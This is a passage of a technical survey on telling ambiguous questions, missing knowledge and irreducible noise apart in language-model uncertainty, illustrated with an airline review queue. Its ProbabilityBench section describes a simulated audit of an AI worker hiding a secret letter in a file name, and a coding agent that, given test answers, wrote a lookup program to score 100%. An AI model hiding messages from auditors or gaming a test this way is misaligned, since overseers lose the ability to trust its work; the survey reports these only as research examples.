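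In *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?*, Nan, He and colleagues (2025) sampled ten answers to each question from a language model and kept the questions whose answers had high entropy. A second language model then read each question with its ten answers and attributed the disagreement to an ambiguous question, a knowledge gap or both. If it found a gap, it also named the missing fact.

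Nan and colleagues had no correct labels for the causes of uncertainty, so they clarified every question and measured how far the entropy fell. If the diagnoses were accurate, clarification should have reduced entropy mainly for the questions diagnosed as ambiguous. With Llama 3 8B on AmbigQA, entropy fell by 37% for those questions and by 24% for the ones diagnosed as knowledge gaps, a modest difference in the expected direction. With GPT-3.5 on a set of school science questions, the drops were 28% and 24%.

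Naming the missing fact sometimes had a larger effect. Nan and colleagues searched the web for the fact and put a short explanation before the question. GPT-4o's accuracy on hard physics questions where it had been unsure rose from 30% to 72%, while Llama 3 8B's rose only from 28% to 35%. Of 40 physics and chemistry questions they examined by hand, the model still got 23 wrong, usually because of faulty logic or calculation. For those questions, someone who can work through the problem would be more useful than someone who can supply a fact.

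The method applies only to questions on which the ten answers differ, so it can't diagnose an error that the model makes every time. Comparing answers from different models might reveal some of these errors, but it would take more computation.

### Signals inside the model

All of these methods require many replies to each message. In *Mind the Ambiguity*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) instead look for signs of ambiguity in the numbers a model computes as it processes a question. They took clear medical exam questions and had GPT-4o rewrite each one with missing details, vaguer wording or mild contradictions. They then fed both versions to a model, recorded these numbers at the last word of the prompt, and trained a simple linear classifier, called a *probe*, to tell the two versions apart.

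On one set of questions, the probe's AUROC was at least 0.989 for all four models tested, while asking the models directly about the ambiguity gave AUROCs between 0.55 and 0.83. On another set, not used for training, the probe's AUROC ranged from 0.89 to nearly 1. The probe added almost no time to each answer, whereas methods that sampled repeatedly took between 10 and 35 seconds per question.

These scores may be high partly because the probe is detecting GPT-4o's style, since GPT-4o wrote all of Liu and colleagues' ambiguous questions and none of the clear ones. Human checkers confirmed that the rewritten questions were fluent and ambiguous, but patients may leave out details in different ways.

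Liu and colleagues also simulated a system that asks for clarification whenever the probe flags a question. Accuracy rose by an average of 9.5 percentage points. The simulation used only ambiguous questions and replaced each flagged one with its clear original, as if the patient had supplied every missing detail. A detector that flagged every question would have done even better on this test. An airline would also have to count the customers it bothers with unnecessary questions, and it would need access to the model's internal activity, which commercial services usually don't provide.

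Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, use a similar probe to look for missing knowledge. After the words "Vänern is the largest lake in", only one continuation is right, and a model that hesitates lacks a fact. After "Vänern is", many continuations are fine. To label thousands of such cases without human help, they compared a small model with a much larger one:

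1. They collected the places in a text where the small model was unsure of the next word or word fragment.
2. If the large model was almost certain there, they labelled the small model's uncertainty epistemic.
3. If the large model was about as unsure as the small one, they labelled it aleatoric.
4. They trained a probe to predict the label from the small model's internal activity alone.

With Llama models of 7 and 65 billion parameters, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.93 on new Wikipedia articles, compared with 0.54 for the small model's own entropy. The same probe scored 0.79 on code and 0.88 on question-and-answer forums, although it was trained only on Wikipedia. Ahdritz and colleagues got these results partly by leaving out borderline cases. When they included those cases, accuracy fell from about 85% to 75%.

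The labels depend on what the large model has learned. If neither model has learned a fact, the method labels the uncertainty aleatoric, as Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge. Uncertainty about the airline's new fare would get this label, because no larger model has learned the rule either. The probe identifies questions that a bigger model could answer, so it suits a system that passes hard cases from a cheap model to an expensive one. If it were used to trigger human review, it would fail to flag questions that only the staff can answer.

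### Testing whether a hint changes the prediction

Ahdritz and colleagues also tried a method that needs no larger model. They put one of the small model's own guesses in its prompt, as if it came from another document, and then repeated the original text. They reasoned that a model tends to copy the guess when it lacks a fact, but largely ignores it when it has learned that many continuations are possible. With the same pair of Llama models, this method had an AUROC of 0.68. With Pythia models, it scored at most 0.54 and did no better than ordinary entropy.

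An ordinary model has no particular reason to treat hints this way. In *Experts Don't Cheat*, Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) train a model to do so. Each training example contains a question and two answers drawn independently from the same source, such as two randomly chosen experts. The model learns to predict the first answer from the question, and the second from the question and the first answer. Seeing the first answer helps the model predict the second if it doesn't know how experts answer such questions, but not if it already does.

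To score an answer y to a question x, they compute the model's probability for y twice, first without a hint and then with y itself presented as the first expert's answer:

V(y) = p(y) × [p(y after seeing y) − p(y)]

V is the variance of q, the true probability of y, across all the questions that the model can't tell apart. The two answers to any given question are independent, so the chance that both are y is q². The average of q² over these questions equals p(y) × p(y after seeing y), the model's predicted probability that both answers are y. Subtracting p(y)², the square of the average of q, gives the variance of q.

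The coins from the earlier examples show how V works. For each coin, the model gives heads a probability of 50% before it sees any toss.

| Coin | Probability of heads after seeing one head | V |
|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 50% | 0 |
| Coin of unknown bias | 67% | 0.083 |
| Trick coin with two heads or two tails | 100% | 0.25 |

### What paired answers guarantee

Johnson and colleagues prove that V equals the average squared gap between the model's probability and the true one if the model's predictions of pairs are *calibrated*, meaning that pairs it gives a 20% chance occur 20% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Suppose the model gives "refund" a probability of 50% and V is 0.0025, a standard deviation of five percentage points. By Chebyshev's inequality, the true probability then lies between 35% and 65% for at least eight in nine of the messages with these scores.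 The same approach yields tests for answers that no expert would give.

The guarantee needs no assumption about how the true probabilities depend on the input. Johnson and colleagues note that without such an assumption, one answer per question is generally not enough to tell how close a model is to the truth. In one example, they used networks too simple to fit a curve. The networks in an ensemble gave similar wrong answers, so the ensemble's estimate of uncertainty was low, while the paired method correctly estimated the size of the error. The paired method also outperformed existing methods on ambiguous photographs. Their language experiments used small models and artificial text, so it is less clear how well a large commercial model would learn to predict pairs.

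A review queue can't rely on the guarantee for each message, because it holds only on average over messages that the model treats alike. It also assumes that new messages come from the same mix as the training data. A model trained on pairs may have learned that agents agree about fares with unfamiliar names, and it would then give the new fare a high V. But the proof doesn't ensure this for a fare unlike any in the data.

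For the unclear cancellation, V would be close to zero. Two agents would guess independently between Rome and Oslo, so the first guess doesn't help predict the second. Using paired answers therefore separates the fare question from the cancellation, but treats the cancellation as noise. Input clarification ensembling can identify the cancellation, but it can't separate the fare question from noise. A system that used both methods could in principle recognise an unclear request by disagreement between clarifications, a missing rule by a high V, and noise by low values of both.

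More than two answers per question give more information about the true probabilities. If q is the true probability of a "yes" to a yes-or-no question, two answers are enough to estimate the noise measured as a variance, because the average of q(1 − q) is half the chance that two independent answers differ. Entropy is a more complicated function of q and can't be recovered exactly from pairs. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* extends the approach to k independent answers per input. A model calibrated in this stronger sense predicts a distribution of possible values of q, and its aleatoric estimate matches the true aleatoric uncertainty, averaged over all the inputs that receive the same prediction.

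Collecting these answers takes staff time. To get two replies to each of 5,000 past messages, the airline's agents would have to write 10,000 replies, which would use its entire review budget for 20 days. The agents must also work separately. If the second agent copies the first one's guess about the cancellation, the first guess perfectly predicts the second, and the model learns to treat an unanswerable message as a gap in its own knowledge.

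The standby seat question has no second independent answer, because tomorrow's flight will leave only once. Two standby passengers on the same flight can't supply one. If many booked travellers don't turn up, both passengers are likely to get a seat, so one outcome helps to predict the other, and V would be high even though no agent could have known either outcome in advance.

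## Tests of whether a language model's uncertainty reveals its source

Methods for separating unclear questions from missing knowledge need extra samples, extra models or special training. A company is more likely to use an ordinary uncertainty score, a single number per message such as the entropy of several sampled replies or the confidence a model states when asked. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 tested how such scores change with the reason for the uncertainty.

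### One question in three versions

*Why Don't You Know?* compares three versions of the same question, so the topic stays the same while the source of uncertainty changes. The researchers started with questions that have several right answers and had GPT-5 rewrite each one in three ways:

- For *one valid answer*, GPT-5 added a detail that ruled out all the other answers. A model can then be unsure only because it lacks knowledge.
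- For *several valid answers*, it asked for any one of them, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War."
- For *input ambiguity*, it took the one-answer version and removed a detail that the answer depends on. For example, a question about a language of the Jammu region would mention only "that region".

Graduate students checked every version and edited 218 of the 592 ambiguous ones, mostly because GPT-5 had removed too much or too little. The final data set has 539 complete triplets.

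Five models answered the questions: GPT-4.1 and four open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers applied 16 uncertainty methods to the answers and scored each method by its *prediction rejection ratio*, which measures how much the remaining answers improve as a system discards the most uncertain ones first. A score of 0 is equivalent to discarding answers at random, and 1 to discarding all the wrong answers first. For an ambiguous question, only a request for clarification counted as right.

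The table shows the average ratio over the five models for four of the methods. *Semantic density* measures how much probability the model assigns to replies close in meaning to its main answer.

| Method | One valid answer | Several valid answers | One-answer and ambiguous questions | All three versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 | 0.379 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |
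| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |

On average, all 16 methods did worse when missing knowledge was not the only source of uncertainty, and their ranking changed. Semantic density ranked first on questions with one valid answer but tenth on the mixture of all three versions. An airline that chose a method by testing it on clear factual questions could therefore end up with one that works poorly on its real mail.

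### Opposite errors in the same queue

Questions with several valid answers, such as the one about desert animals, make the uncertainty score too high. Suppose a customer asks the airline to suggest an evening flight to Rome, and the model considers eight flights equally good. The entropy is three bits, while a fare question with a 60% to 40% split between two answers has only 0.97 bits. A queue sorted by entropy would put the flight suggestion first, although an agent would have nothing to correct.

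This problem was worst for the two strongest models. The ratio for stated confidence fell from 0.855 to 0.295 with GPT-4.1, and from 0.764 to 0.076 with the largest open model, Llama 3.3 70B. With two of the smaller models, several methods did slightly better on questions with more than one valid answer. *Why Don't You Know?* suggests that a small model may have learned only one of the answers and so give it every time. If so, an airline that switches to a model that has learned more of the answers could get more false alarms of this kind.

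Ambiguous questions make the score too low. The models usually picked one interpretation and kept to it, so their uncertainty was lower than on clear questions they got wrong. If the airline's model always chooses the Rome booking for the unclear cancellation, the message goes to the bottom of the queue, and nobody finds out that the customer meant Oslo. Moving the cutoff can't fix both errors, because a higher cutoff removes some of the harmless flight suggestions from review but makes it even less likely that anyone will see the cancellation.

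In *Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering*, Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) argue that such errors are built into most current methods, which measure whether a model's answers are consistent, not whether they are correct. They also found that the methods disagree about which cases are uncertain. On a set of science questions, they compared the 10% of cases with the highest semantic entropy with the 10% in which the model was least confident that its answer was true. The two groups shared only about 15% of their cases, compared with the 10% expected by chance.

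All five models in the main experiment of *Why Don't You Know?* are well behind the frontier of late 2026. A smaller test of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, using five methods that need only the reply text, showed the same pattern. Stated confidence held up best with GPT-5.4, where the ratio was 0.625 for one valid answer, 0.475 for several and 0.577 when ambiguous questions were mixed in. With GPT-5.6, the ratios were 0.478, 0.209 and 0.387. These two models are also older than the current leaders, so the falls may be larger or smaller today.

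### Why knowing many answers can look like ignorance

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, explain mathematically why uncertainty scores work on questions with one answer and lose their guarantee on others. They compare the model's probabilities, p, with the true probabilities of the answers, p*. Cross-entropy loss then splits into two parts:

CE(p*, p) = H(p*) + KL(p* ‖ p)

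Tomov and colleagues call H(p*), the entropy of the true answers, aleatoric uncertainty. They call the last term, the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, epistemic uncertainty. It is the extra loss from using the model's probabilities instead of the true ones. This term measures the model's actual error, whereas conditional regret is the error expected under the model's own beliefs.

If only one answer is right, H(p*) is zero and the extra loss is −log₂ of the probability that the model gives to that answer. High entropy then guarantees a sizeable extra loss. With two possible answers and an entropy of at least 0.9 bits, neither answer can have a probability above 68%, so the extra loss is at least 0.55 bits.

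A model with low entropy can still be wrong, but a model with low average loss can't be confidently wrong very often. Suppose a model assigns at least 95% probability to one answer on half of all questions, and its average loss over all questions is 0.2 bits. Each confident mistake has a loss of at least 4.3 bits, so at most about 9% of the confident answers can be mistakes. This helps explain why entropy is a useful warning of error on ordinary trivia questions.

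Both arguments fail when more than one answer can be right. A 50% prediction has one bit of extra loss on the fare question, which has one correct rule, but none on the standby seat if the true odds are 50%. As with the two coins, no score calculated from the prediction alone can distinguish these cases. Tomov and colleagues prove that any prediction could be exactly right or have an error of at least log₂ K bits, where K is the number of possible answers.

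Using an ensemble doesn't restore the guarantee. If one model is certain that the standby passenger will get a seat and another is certain that they won't, the mutual information is one bit, the maximum. Yet the models' average, 50%, may be the correct probability. Both models would then be badly wrong, with errors that happen to cancel. The example shows that mutual information can mislead, but not how often.

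Tomov and colleagues estimated the true probabilities for about 3,000 questions by counting how often Wikipedia states each answer. For "What is the name of one princess in Frozen?", they found 188 mentions of Elsa and 91 of Anna, so they set the probabilities at 67% and 33%. They then tested how often each score correctly identifies which of two questions has more epistemic uncertainty. Guessing would give a result of 0.5.

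| Score | Trivia, one right answer | Questions written to have several answers | Ambiguous Google queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Mutual information among three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

The ranges cover six language models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. Probes of the models' internal activity did little better, reaching at most 0.65 on questions written to have several answers. On the most ambiguous questions, some scores were reversed, since varied replies tended to mean that the model knew the range of valid answers and a single repeated reply that it didn't.

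These results matter less to a review queue than they may seem to. A model that answers "Elsa" every time has a large error by this measure because it ignores Anna, but its answer is correct and an agent would have nothing to change. The Wikipedia counts also only approximate the true probabilities, although Tomov and colleagues got similar estimates from other collections of text. Their theory concerns ambiguity that no clarification can resolve, so it applies more to the standby seat and the flight suggestion than to the unclear cancellation.

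### Predicting wrong answers to ambiguous questions

Uncertainty scores can still identify wrong answers for human review when questions are ambiguous, though less well than when they are clear. In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) trained a small network to predict errors from six uncertainty scores. On AmbigQA, the prediction rejection ratio for Qwen3-14B was 0.645 on clear questions and 0.433 on ambiguous ones. Across all five models they tested, the ratio on ambiguous questions was between 0.39 and 0.51, above the 0 expected from chance.

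This qualifies the near-chance results of Tomov and colleagues, but the two studies measure different things. Staliūnaitė and colleagues accept any listed answer as correct, so a model that always answers "Elsa" makes no error. They also trained their network on examples of right and wrong answers, whereas semantic entropy and mutual information need no such training. The studies' results agree on one score, which involves prompting a model repeatedly and was designed to detect missing knowledge even when a question has several answers. Its ratio on AmbigQA with Qwen3-14B was only 0.014.

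Staliūnaitė and colleagues then tested whether information about ambiguity helps predict errors. They trained one network to predict errors on ambiguous questions and another to predict errors on clear ones, and weighted the two predictions by the estimated chance that the question was ambiguous. With semantic entropy as the only score, the ratio on AmbigQA rose from 0.421 to 0.513. With all six scores, it rose only from 0.555 to 0.571, and replacing the estimates with human annotators' ambiguity labels raised it to 0.575. So even a perfect ambiguity detector would have added little to a system that already combined several scores.

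The detector was only moderately accurate, with an AUROC between 0.69 and 0.73 on AmbigQA and about 0.62 on TriviaQA. Yet its estimates often helped more than the labels it was meant to predict. On TriviaQA, they raised the ratio for the repeated-prompting score from 0.204 to 0.568, whereas it was 0.196 with the labels. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that a graded probability is more useful than a yes-or-no label. The detector may also have picked up signs of error unrelated to ambiguity, which would explain why the labels did not help. The reported gains are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers chose the network settings on the same AmbigQA and TriviaQA questions that they used for the results.

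In one of their examples, the question "How many levels are there in Pac-Man?" has two accepted answers, 256 in total and 21 before the game stops getting harder. Semantic entropy alone implied a 74% chance of error, and adding the ambiguity estimate reduced this to almost zero. Whether the lower figure is correct depends on what counts as an error. It is correct if either answer is acceptable, but *Why Don't You Know?* would count both as wrong because the model should have asked which was meant. If the airline's system accepted either reading of the unclear cancellation, as in the Pac-Man example, it would give the message a low priority, even though cancelling the wrong flight would be expensive.

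### Cases with exact probabilities

When an outcome depends partly on chance, a single result is weak evidence about whether a model's predicted probability was correct. If a committee rejects a paper that had an 86% chance of acceptance, the record contains only the rejection, and a model that correctly predicted 86% looks wrong. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by inventing the process that produces the outcomes.

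In each of Dai and colleagues' three simulated worlds, a fixed rule determines the outcome from a set of factors. The model reads a short memo that reveals only some of the factors. The researchers know the probability of every combination of factors, so for any memo they can calculate the exact probability of each outcome from the combinations that fit it. These probabilities give the Bayes error.

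One world concerns an audit of an AI worker that may have hidden a secret letter in a file name. The worker does so half of the time, by putting the secret letter in a certain position. Otherwise, the letter in that position is random. Suppose the memo narrows the secret down to m letters, and the letter in the file name is one of them. The chance of seeing that particular letter is 1/m if the worker hid the secret and 1/26 if it didn't. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the worker hid the secret is

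(1/m) / (1/m + 1/26) = 26 / (26 + m)

This is 76% if the memo leaves eight possible letters and 96% if it names the secret letter. The second figure is below 100% because a random letter can still match by accident. Over all cases, the Bayes error is 1.9% when the auditor knows the exact letter and 14.5% when the auditor knows only the broad range.

The other two worlds are peer review and credit risk. In the credit world, the Bayes error, which is the lowest error rate achievable from the memo alone, is 2.6% if the memo includes all eight factors about a company and 10.8% if it leaves out the company's cash reserves. An analyst could therefore remove most of the error in the second case by looking up the reserves. The remaining 2.6% comes from a random adjustment that no memo mentions, so no reviewer could remove it.

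The benchmark scores a model by the KL divergence between the exact probability and the one the model reports, so zero is a perfect score. Dai and colleagues gave 16 models 25 worked examples each and then tested them on 900 new cases per world. Eight of the models were ordinary generative models, and eight were *decision models*, which return a probability directly instead of writing text. GPT-5.6 Terra had the lowest average error in the peer-review world, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the lowest in the other two. However, decision models produced ten of the fourteen results that no other model beat on both cost and accuracy.

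More examples didn't always help. In the peer-review world, a decision model called Jev had an error of 0.248 with no examples and 0.203 with 50, but the error of GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheap generative model, rose from 0.199 to 0.411. With 50 examples, Luna did worse than a predictor that ignored the memos and gave every paper the overall acceptance rate of 24.1%, which would have an error of about 0.36. Luna's results varied considerably between runs, however.

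The usual calibration test can miss such differences, because a predictor that gives every paper the overall acceptance rate would pass it perfectly. Accuracy on observed outcomes can also mislead. When Dai and colleagues deliberately gave a coding agent the test answers for one set of credit cases, it wrote a program that looked up the answers and scored 100%. Calculated from the exact probabilities, the expected accuracy of the program's decisions was 96.1%, below the 97.5% that the best possible predictor would achieve from the memos.

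For the airline, a good score on a test like this would be evidence that a predicted 50% for a standby seat reflects the real odds, but not that the model can identify the source of its uncertainty. A model can report the right probability of default without recognizing that the cash reserves are missing from the memo, or that an analyst could look them up. Customer e-mails may also be harder than the memos, which follow fixed templates and each have only two possible outcomes.

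### Recognising ambiguity without asking

A system that can identify an unclear question may still not act on this. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten older models on 1,000 AmbigQA questions, of which human annotators had marked 575 as ambiguous and 425 as clear. In one test, the models answered the questions. In another, they judged whether each question was ambiguous. The table shows five of the ten models.

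| Model | Ambiguous questions it judged ambiguous | Clear questions it judged ambiguous | Ambiguous questions on which it asked for clarification |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% |

GPT-4 judged 85% of the ambiguous questions to be clear. GPT-4o recognised about 462 of the 575 ambiguous questions but asked for clarification on only about three. Su and Cardie suggest that training is the cause, because human raters reward answers that seem helpful and a clarifying question may seem less helpful. They didn't test this explanation.

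*Why Don't You Know?* found similar behaviour on its 539 ambiguous questions. GPT-4.1 never asked for clarification, and the highest rate among the five models was 3.5%. However, the prompt required a one-sentence reply containing only the answer, which probably discouraged the models from asking anything.

The first column of the table also overstates how well the models in Su and Cardie's study recognized ambiguity. Much of GPT-4o's apparent skill came from calling most questions ambiguous. It labeled 62% of the clear questions ambiguous, as well as 65% of the ambiguous questions that annotators had rewritten to have only one meaning.

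An airline could partly correct a failure to act by having the model judge whether each message is clear before replying, and having the system write to the customer if the model judges it unclear. With GPT-4o's error rates, this step would catch 462 of the 575 ambiguous questions but also ask for clarification on 263 of the 425 clear ones. This step can't correct a failure of detection, because a model that always assumes the customer means the Rome booking gives the system no reason to ask.

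Giving a model more information can make it less likely to ask for clarification. When Su and Cardie added relevant Wikipedia passages to the prompt, average accuracy rose from 54% to 67% on clear questions and from 46% to 55% on ambiguous ones. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet asked for clarification on 0.3% of ambiguous questions, down from 2.3%, and GPT-4o recognised 62% of them as ambiguous, down from 80%. Su and Cardie think the models treat supporting text as a sign that a question is answerable. An airline that supplies its fare rules with every message may therefore help the model answer the fare question but also make it more likely to cancel the wrong flight.

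## What a fixed review budget buys under each signal

A direct way to compare uncertainty scores is to select the same number of cases with each score and measure how much error falls when people review or label those cases. Researchers first made such comparisons in active learning, where the budget pays for training labels.

### Labels that improve a model

In *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) aimed to train a classifier with as few labels as possible. They requested a label for the example with the highest mutual information between its label and the model's parameters. Choosing the example with the highest entropy is a more obvious method, but it keeps requesting labels that teach the model nothing, because the entropy of noisy examples stays high however much the model learns.

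One of Houlsby and colleagues' artificial data sets had a block of noisy points on the boundary between two classes. Selecting by entropy did badly on it. So did selecting by the votes of a committee of models, because a vote doesn't record how confident each model is. On an artificial data set without noise, entropy and mutual information chose equally well. Entropy also did about as well as mutual information on many of the real data sets, which Houlsby and colleagues took as a sign that those contained little noise. An airline that receives few questions like the standby one would therefore gain little by switching from entropy to mutual information.

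A training label is useful for its effect on later predictions, while a review is useful if it corrects the case in hand. Suppose 50 messages about the new fare arrive on the same day. The first answer may be enough for training, and labelling the other 49 would then add almost nothing. *BatchBALD* (2019) describes how this waste can arise. The mutual-information method was designed to label one example at a time and retrain after each, but retraining a deep network takes so long that users normally label the highest-scoring examples together. If the messages are live decisions, however, all 50 need a correct answer, so 50 reviews could prevent 50 mistakes, unless someone adds the rule to the system after the first.

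### Predictions that count as labels

*Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) studies buying labels for a judge, a language model that evaluates material in place of human experts. Experts may disagree, so the judge has to predict how a whole group would divide. The experts' disagreement is aleatoric because more labels will not remove it, while uncertainty about how they would divide is epistemic.

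Lail's method has four steps:

1. The judge predicts the share of experts who would choose each label.
2. A regression estimates how many real labels this prediction is worth, which Lail calls the *trust* in it. The regression uses features such as how closely the item resembles items that people have already labelled.
3. The method converts the prediction into that number of pseudo-labels.
4. It adds any real labels to the pseudo-labels and recalculates the shares.

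Suppose the judge predicts 60% for A, 30% for B and 10% for C, and we trust that prediction as much as five human labels. The prediction then counts as 3 labels for A, 1.5 for B and 0.5 for C. If five people label the item, and one chooses A and four choose B, the totals become 4, 5.5 and 0.5. The new estimate is 40% for A, 55% for B and 5% for C.

These totals define a *Dirichlet distribution*, which assigns a probability to every possible division of the group and narrows as the totals grow. The total uncertainty is the entropy of the estimated shares, and the epistemic part is the mutual information between the next label and the true shares.

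### Dice with known odds

Lail first tested the method on 500 simulated three-sided dice, where each roll stood for one expert's label. The judge, GPT-5.6 Terra, read a description of each die and predicted the results of 100 rolls. Some descriptions contained no information about the die's bias and others nearly determined it. The method then received between zero and ten actual rolls.

The epistemic estimate had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the true error and only 0.08 with the true disagreement, which for a die is the entropy of its rolls. The aleatoric estimate had a correlation of 0.45 with disagreement and −0.12 with error. This is a cleaner separation than many ensembles achieve, but Lail helped the regression by giving it the level of detail in each description, which indicates how much the judge could have known about the die. An airline would need a substitute for that feature.

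Total entropy also correlated fairly well with error, at 0.57. The judge predicted equal odds when it had no information, so the dice it had the least information about already had high entropy. When Lail compared the two rankings under a fixed budget, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

Escalating the dice with the lowest stated confidence did no better than choosing dice at random. The judge's stated confidence averaged 91 out of 100 when the description contained no information and 15 when it was complete enough for almost exact predictions. The high average may reflect confidence that equal odds were the best available guess, not that they were the die's true odds.

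### A hundred opinions on each sentence pair

Lail's second test used real disagreement from ChaosNLI, a data set introduced by Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*. Each pair of sentences has 100 labels from annotators who decided whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. For the part that Lail used, Nie and colleagues had picked pairs on which only three of five earlier annotators agreed, so contested cases are far more common than in ordinary mail.

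For each of 3,113 pairs, Lail set aside half the labels for scoring and revealed between zero and ten of the others. Lail then used each rule to choose 10% of the pairs, or 311, for further labels. The error on a pair is the sum of the differences between the estimated and actual shares, which runs from 0 to 2. The table shows the total error each rule removed.

| Rule for choosing pairs | Error removed | Advantage over entropy of the judge's prediction (95% interval) |
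|---|---|---|
| Mutual information (epistemic) | 15.0 | +6.8 (+1.7 to +11.9) |
| Fewest labels first | 14.3 | +6.1 (0.0 to +12.4) |
| Expected value of one more label (epistemic) | 12.7 | +4.5 (−2.2 to +9.4) |
| Spread of the plausible shares (epistemic) | 12.1 | +3.9 (−1.7 to +10.7) |
| Random choice | 8.3 | +0.1 (−5.5 to +5.6) |
| Entropy of the judge's prediction (total) | 8.2 | n/a |
| Lowest stated confidence | 8.1 | −0.1 (−5.8 to +5.1) |
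| Entropy after adding the revealed labels (total) | 6.9 | −1.2 (−6.0 to +3.3) |

Ranking by mutual information removed 83% more error than ranking by total uncertainty. Neither total uncertainty nor stated confidence did better than chance. The improvement per pair was small, however. It totaled 15.0 units over 311 pairs, or about 0.05 per pair, while the judge's predictions were off by 0.46 on average.

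The statistical evidence is also weaker than the 83% suggests. Lail planned to judge the method by the expected value of one more label, but that comparison was inconclusive. The mutual-information ranking was an exploratory result and the best of seven rules, so its interval probably overstates how certain the gain is. The advantage grew to 12.8 units with a 20% budget, but there was no clear difference with budgets below 10%.

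Choosing the pairs with the fewest labels worked about as well as using mutual information. The regression assigned nearly the same trust to every pair, equivalent to about five labels, so most of the variation in evidence came from the number of revealed labels. The experiment therefore did not test the more ambitious part of the method, recognising items unfamiliar to the judge.

### When the rankings agree

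Lail's formula for the expected value of one more label explains why the count mattered so much. If m₁, m₂ and so on are the estimated shares and n is the total number of pseudo-labels and real labels, the expected fall in squared error is

Δ = (1 − Σ mⱼ²) / (n + 1)²

The numerator of Δ is largest when the shares are even, so it orders items much as entropy does, and identically when there are only two possible labels. If n is the same for every item, the denominator doesn't affect the order, so ranking by Δ is nearly the same as ranking by total uncertainty.

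The rankings differ when n varies. An item with a 50/50 split and 15 labels' worth of evidence has a Δ of 0.5/256, or 0.002. An item with an 80/20 split and five labels' worth has a Δ of 0.32/36, or 0.009. Entropy ranks the first item higher, although a label for the second is worth more than four times as much. In Lail's simulations, where the method's assumptions held exactly, entropy ranking lost about a third of the achievable error reduction when only the number of labels varied. When the evidence was equal, it lost nothing compared with epistemic ranking.

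A message that has just reached the airline has no labels. If trust is also the same for every message, n is constant, and the epistemic queue will be almost the same as the entropy queue. The ChaosNLI result is therefore more relevant to a company deciding which partly labelled items need further opinions. To help with new mail, the method would have to assign low trust to predictions about the new fare and high trust to predictions about familiar ones.

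### Ignorance about the classes that matter

Studies of deferral measure how good the decisions on cases are. In *Not Just How Much, But Where*, Toure and Stephens (2026) compared ten scores for deferring photographs of eyes with possible diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can destroy sight. They sorted the images into four grades, two of which require treatment. Their main measure takes the images that the model keeps and require treatment, and calculates the share that the model calls safe.

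They argue that mutual information treats all ignorance alike, even if the model is only unsure which of two harmless grades applies. They therefore split it approximately into one part for each grade k:

Cₖ = (variance of the predicted probability of k) / (2 × its average)

Dividing by the average prevents rare grades from getting very low scores. If the sampled predictions for a grade have a standard deviation of four percentage points, Cₖ is about 0.013 when the average is 6% and 0.0016 when it is 50%.

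The second column of the table combines the results for every possible budget into one number, and lower is better.

| Score used to defer | Missed critical cases, all budgets combined | Missed critical cases when deferring 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.604 | 40.1% |
| Mutual information | 0.436 | 33.9% |
| Raw variance, summed over the critical grades | 0.650 | 40.9% |
| Largest Cₖ among the critical grades | 0.285 | 30.2% |

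Here mutual information clearly beats entropy. The further gain from Cₖ is harder to interpret, because Cₖ also uses information about which grades are dangerous, while entropy and mutual information do not. None of the ten policies added that information to a measure of total uncertainty, for example by ranking the images that the model called safe by their predicted probability of critical disease. Some of the gain may therefore come from the information about dangerous grades rather than from measuring epistemic uncertainty.

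The ranking also depended on how the researchers produced the sampled predictions. When they switched to Monte Carlo dropout, the largest critical Cₖ scored 0.419, barely better than mutual information at 0.425. The best measure, at 0.197, also tracks whether probability moves between safe and critical grades from one sample to the next. Toure and Stephens conclude that the source of the samples matters at least as much as the formula.

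### The rule that turns uncertainty into a queue

In *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, Maganti (2026) tested how much the scoring formula matters. A network marked the blood vessels in 20 retinal photographs, and the system deferred the pixels with the highest uncertainty scores. When the score was mutual information from Monte Carlo dropout, deferring 10% of the pixels reduced the error rate on the rest by 14.7%. Multiplying that score by how close the prediction was to 50% increased the reduction to 38.6%.

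Maganti then replaced dropout with *test-time augmentation*, which compares the network's predictions for flipped and rotated copies of an image. With the same multiplication, the reduction was 43.2%. So in this comparison, changing the rule helped more than changing the source of the uncertainty.

The successful rule restores part of what mutual information leaves out, because closeness to 50% measures total uncertainty. Disagreement far from 50% usually leaves the best answer unchanged, just as it does when one estimate of the chance of a refund is 60% and another is 90%.

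Maganti and Gowda later found that designs like this one put dropout at a disadvantage by applying it only near the end of the network. When they applied dropout in several layers and allowed both methods the same number of predictions, test-time augmentation led dropout by an average of about 0.035 AUROC in their main comparison, compared with 0.16 in the earlier study. A score calculated from the ordinary predicted probability was nearly as good as augmentation, which beat it in seven of nine combinations of data set and network, usually by a small margin, and lost in the other two.

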